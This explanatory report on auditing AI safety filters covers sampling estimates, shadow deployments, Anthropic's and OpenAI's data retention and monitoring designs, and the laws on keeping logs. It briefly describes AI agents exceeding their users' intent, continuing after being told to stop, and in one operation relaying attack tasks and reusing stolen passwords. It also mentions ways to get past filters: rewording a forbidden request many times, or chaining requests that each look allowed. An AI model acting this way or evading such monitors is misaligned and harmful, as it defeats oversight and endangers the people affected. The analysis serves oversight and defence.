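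Suppose that 10,000 of a million unflagged exchanges scored just below the threshold and the other 990,000 scored much lower. Reviewers read 5,000 from each group, so each harmful exchange they find represents two in the first group and 198 in the second. If they find 40 in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 80 missed harmful exchanges. But by the 3/n rule, the second group could still contain nearly 600. The method counts near misses well but is weak on harmful exchanges that scored far below the threshold, which are what a skilled attacker tries to produce.

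Reviewers' own mistakes matter more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction. If q is the share of the sample that reviewers label harmful, r their recall and f the share of harmless items they wrongly label harmful, the true share is

(q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 0.02%, or two finds in 10,000 exchanges. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly label one harmless exchange in 10,000 as harmful, the estimate falls from 200 per million to about 111. If they wrongly label two in 10,000, it falls to zero, and both finds could be mistakes. Meta's *Prevalence* says the company may have two people label each item, with a third to settle disagreements. Rereading the two finds takes almost no work, but checking for harm that the first reader missed means rereading the other 9,998 exchanges.

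Pinterest's system labels its samples with a language model and stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy with each day's results. Without this record, a change in how the model applies the rules might be mistaken for a rise in harmful content.

### Scoring without acting

A shadow deployment, like the month-long one Cunningham and colleagues ran, lets an operator count how often a new filter would refuse real users' requests before the filter starts refusing them.

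Shadow scores also show where two filters disagree. Suppose that on a million exchanges the current filter flags 1,000, the new one flags 600, and both flag 500 of the same exchanges. To compare the filters, reviewers need to read only the 600 exchanges that one flagged and the other passed. If 10 of the 500 flagged only by the old filter are harmful, and 20 of the 100 flagged only by the new one are, then switching would catch 10 more harmful exchanges and raise 410 fewer false alarms. This comparison misses harmful exchanges that both filters passed, so the operator still needs a random sample to estimate recall.

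The new filter doesn't protect anyone during the trial, so a service that handles dangerous subjects would normally leave its old filter on. This makes the comparison less complete, because when the old filter blocks a request, the main model writes no answer and an exchange classifier running in shadow has only the request to judge.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people will react to being blocked. Some users will rephrase a harmless question and trigger a second flag, and others will leave. An attacker who never sees the new filter's refusals has no reason to try to get around them, so a low flag rate during a shadow deployment is not evidence that the filter can resist attacks.

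The audit trail has to mark shadow verdicts clearly. An entry with a score of 0.97 and the action "blocked" would be false if the user received the answer. The correct entry is "would have blocked; answer delivered", with the version of the filter that was in control.

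## Who keeps the records and who may read them

An audit trail can hold scores, thresholds and version numbers without holding anything a user wrote. But someone has to read the conversation to tell whether a flag was correct, and software that looks for patterns has to compare requests made days apart. Hospitals, banks and law firms often can't let a provider store conversations for either purpose, because they contain patients' notes, unannounced deals or clients' secrets. Many buy access to models under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider won't store prompts and answers after processing them.

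In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering that agreement for its strongest models. By late November it was letting some customers keep the records themselves, and OpenAI had announced a similar system.

### What a filter misses when it forgets

Under zero data retention, a filter still checks every request, but nobody can later compare that request with others. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of what this can miss: an attacker who rewords a forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers it, and a long campaign of espionage or extortion. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

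There is some evidence that such campaigns happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations, covered in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

Some of these cases don't require stored conversations. If an attacker sends 300 versions of a forbidden request and the filter flags 297, a count of flags per account is enough to reveal the attacker, and the operator can delete every prompt immediately. The case for keeping text is much stronger when every request looks harmless. The testers at Trajectory Labs worked around Fable 5.1's filter with requests that Anthropic's policy allows, so a count of flags would have shown little.

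The operator could store a summary of a conversation instead of the full text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. A summary reveals less than the full conversation, but one such as "asked about financing a bid for a rival" could still reveal a merger.

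Keeping text for longer helps a monitor catch misuse that is spread out over time. A monitor that raises an alert after five suspicious requests would catch someone who makes one a week if it kept text for 30 days, but not if it kept text for only seven. But a thief who breaks in once would also get a month of conversations instead of a week's. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period without showing that the period had to be 30 days. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told users on X that unusual activity is easier to spot "over hours or days of behaviour", which supports keeping text for some time, but not obviously for a month.

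### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, on every platform that offers them. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations that had zero data retention had to give it up to use the new models.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log records the access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged material for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

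Who holds the data depends on where the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, Amazon's cloud division AWS stores the conversations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS also does any human review. A bank that already trusts AWS with its records therefore gives up less privacy than one that buys directly from Anthropic.

Some teams on Bedrock had spent three days switching on data sharing for their accounts so that they could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the US government's order took both models offline on 12 June, the setting stayed on even though the teams could no longer use them. InfoQ (2026) advised these teams to restore the zero-retention default.

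Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms, as did the ARC Prize Foundation for its private test. According to Help Net Security, businesses declined because a firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules. Some firms also have legal limits on who may see certain documents, so they objected to Anthropic's reviewers more than to review itself. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is less convincing. It blames privacy rules and says such storage violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is too sweeping because the GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a lawful basis and keeps the data no longer than necessary.

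*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Anthropic also worried that it would lose sales if its rivals didn't adopt a similar one.

### Two ways to leave the records with the customer

OpenAI, by contrast, promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing the requests to OpenAI's staff. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The next table compares both with the June rule.

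| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What automated review reads | Stored prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Prompts and answers from related requests |
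| Who receives alerts | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
| Which people may read the text | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The customer's own staff | The customer's own staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

The column for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards applies when the customer has turned on every option. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

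Alerts in Anthropic's system, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. The monitoring checks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen passwords, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's systems.

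Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic began rolling out its system on Monday 23 November. Customers who use it keep 30 days of prompts and answers themselves. The system is still in public beta, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is to come. In the meantime, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, though AWS plans to end that arrangement on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Everyone else remains under the 30-day rule, which covers models including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

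OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. When it announced the system, OpenAI was still developing the option to store encrypted conversations on its own servers.

### Does the customer keep its privacy?

Anthropic advertised Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as giving customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", which is nearly true for many customers. The difference is that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires somebody to keep a copy of the conversation for 30 days, while under zero retention the provider keeps no copy and the customer decides whether to keep one.

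A stored copy of a conversation can leak, and a court can demand it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention because it had none of their chats to preserve. A customer that stores its own conversations could also receive such an order. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against an AI company could extend to logs on a customer's servers.

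Keeping safety-filter records makes little difference to a bank that already archives its traders' messages for regulators, because it can store the new records under the same controls. But a clinic that chose zero retention so that no record would exist loses most of what it wanted.

The same article argues that a promise about employees doesn't cover the software. The monitoring program, which the provider wrote, has to decrypt a conversation to read it, no matter who holds the keys. Because it can read everything, it could in principle send out more than a category and a severity level.

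Hardware could narrow this gap. The sealed processors that Jin and colleagues used to prove which filter had run could also release the customer's key only to an approved program, so the customer wouldn't have to trust every employee with access to the server. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but he lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are a serious difficulty for filters because every retrained classifier is a new program. The customer must either approve each update, which slows urgent fixes, or trust the provider to approve them, which brings back much of the original problem.

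Zero data retention is also for organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes it as an option for eligible customers of OpenAI's API. A doctor using a hospital's system may have it, but a patient who types the same symptoms into a personal account doesn't. Even for eligible customers, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse so that staff can review and report them.

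### Does everyone else keep their safety?

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a company's password and uses its account to write malware, the company wants to know, can check whether the activity was its own, and can cancel the password. The same is true when an employee's agent breaks into an internal database. The customer's staff can probably judge these cases better than Anthropic's reviewers, because they know what work the company has authorised.

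The arrangement is much weaker when the customer misuses the model, because the alert then goes to the people it is about and mainly warns them that their misuse has been detected. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer and mentions no copy for Anthropic.

Several other safeguards remain, including the filters that check each request. Anthropic chooses who is eligible, and a large regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for a weapons programme. During the transition, Anthropic generally limits zero retention to customers' internal applications, which excludes most people outside those organisations. It can also withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse, but filters on single requests can miss misuse, which is why the monitoring exists.

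OpenAI's design handles this case better. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. It could also notice several customers triggering the same unusual category in the same week. The drawback is that OpenAI may suspend a customer without having seen what happened. If its monitor mistakes a hospital's vaccine research for weapons work, for example, the hospital can appeal, but its best evidence is the research it wanted to keep private.

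A customer may also ignore its alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank's staff hold 200,000 sessions a month and the monitoring flags one in a thousand. Reviewing those 200 cases at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or most of one analyst's month. Serious misuse is rare, so nearly all the cases would be false alarms, and an analyst who has dismissed many of them may dismiss a real one too quickly. A small clinic would get fewer cases but may have nobody trained to read them. A provider could require customers to answer serious alerts within a set time and suspend those that didn't. This would keep the conversations private while giving customers a reason to act on the alerts.

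Customer-held records also make the monitoring harder to improve. Only the customer's staff may read the random samples that would show how much the monitoring misses. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored text to train its classifiers. If the monitor lets an attack through, the provider may never learn of it or use it as a training example.

Customer-held records can therefore provide both privacy and safety against stolen passwords and runaway agents, provided someone reads the alerts. If the customer is dishonest, the records still protect that customer's privacy, but they leave everyone else somewhat less safe. The June rule handled dishonest customers better because reviewers independent of the customer could read what the monitor had flagged.

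### What the law requires

Very little law requires a company to keep a chatbot's filter log. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use those systems to keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk list includes choosing job applicants, marking exams and judging who can repay a loan, but not general conversation. If a bank used a chatbot to assess borrowers, the logging rules would apply to that system, and its filter's decisions would probably belong in the log.

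These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses just mentioned and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal doesn't affect ordinary chatbots, which these duties don't cover.

Article 12 requires records of events, but not of conversations, so a company could keep the filter's scores, versions and actions for six months and delete the text after a day. That would protect users' privacy, but an auditor could then check only which rule the filter applied, not whether it applied the rule correctly.

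Article 55 of the Act requires companies that provide the strongest general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A single death can count as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. A filter's log could be important evidence in such a report, but the article doesn't require the company to keep one.

The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. X must therefore give reasons if it removes a picture that a user made with Grok and posted, but probably not if Grok refuses to make the picture, because X has then removed nothing. It is unsettled whether a private chatbot counts as a hosting service.

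American state laws concentrate on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people were murdered and about 25 injured, falls below that threshold, as do the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

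New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. Both that act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their methods. The reports will contain no information that identifies users.

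| Law | What it requires | Does it reach an ordinary chatbot's filter log? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Event logs for high-risk systems, kept at least six months | No, unless the chatbot is part of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents with the most capable models | No, though a log may supply evidence |
| Digital Services Act | Reasons for removing posts or suspending accounts | Probably not for a refused request |
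| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, if an auditor needs the log |
| California SB 243 | Yearly counts of crisis referrals by companion chatbots | Only as a total |

Logs can matter legally even without a direct duty to keep them. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. If a company had promised to run a particular filter on all traffic, its logs could be the best evidence of whether it did. But a company with poor logs would be harder to catch, so companies have a reason not to keep good ones unless a law or an auditor requires them.

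### What outside auditors can see

Members of the public see refusals and fallback notices on their own requests, and any figures a company publishes. A customer with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sees more, because it can compare each alert with the conversation behind it. But it sees only its own traffic, so a bank, for example, can't tell from its alerts whether the monitor works at other banks.

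Selected outside experts have begun to get more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI, under an agreed scope. They may publish what they find, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This is an improvement on a company's own account of its filters, but access still depends on agreement, and an assessor whose scope doesn't include the filter's logs has no right to demand them.

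Regulators can demand more. The European Commission can require documents from the makers of general-purpose models, and the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to pay for an independent audit every year. A court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit. These powers usually reach only what the company still has, so they rarely help with a conversation deleted months earlier. A company may also decline to share records it still has, as OpenAI did when British Columbia wanted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats.

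When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its new monitoring design. Such an audit would need cooperation from several organisations. If a bank uses Fable through Bedrock with its own storage, for example, the bank holds the conversations, Amazon runs the monitoring, and Anthropic develops the model and its safeguards. An auditor would need records from all three to reconstruct one disputed alert.
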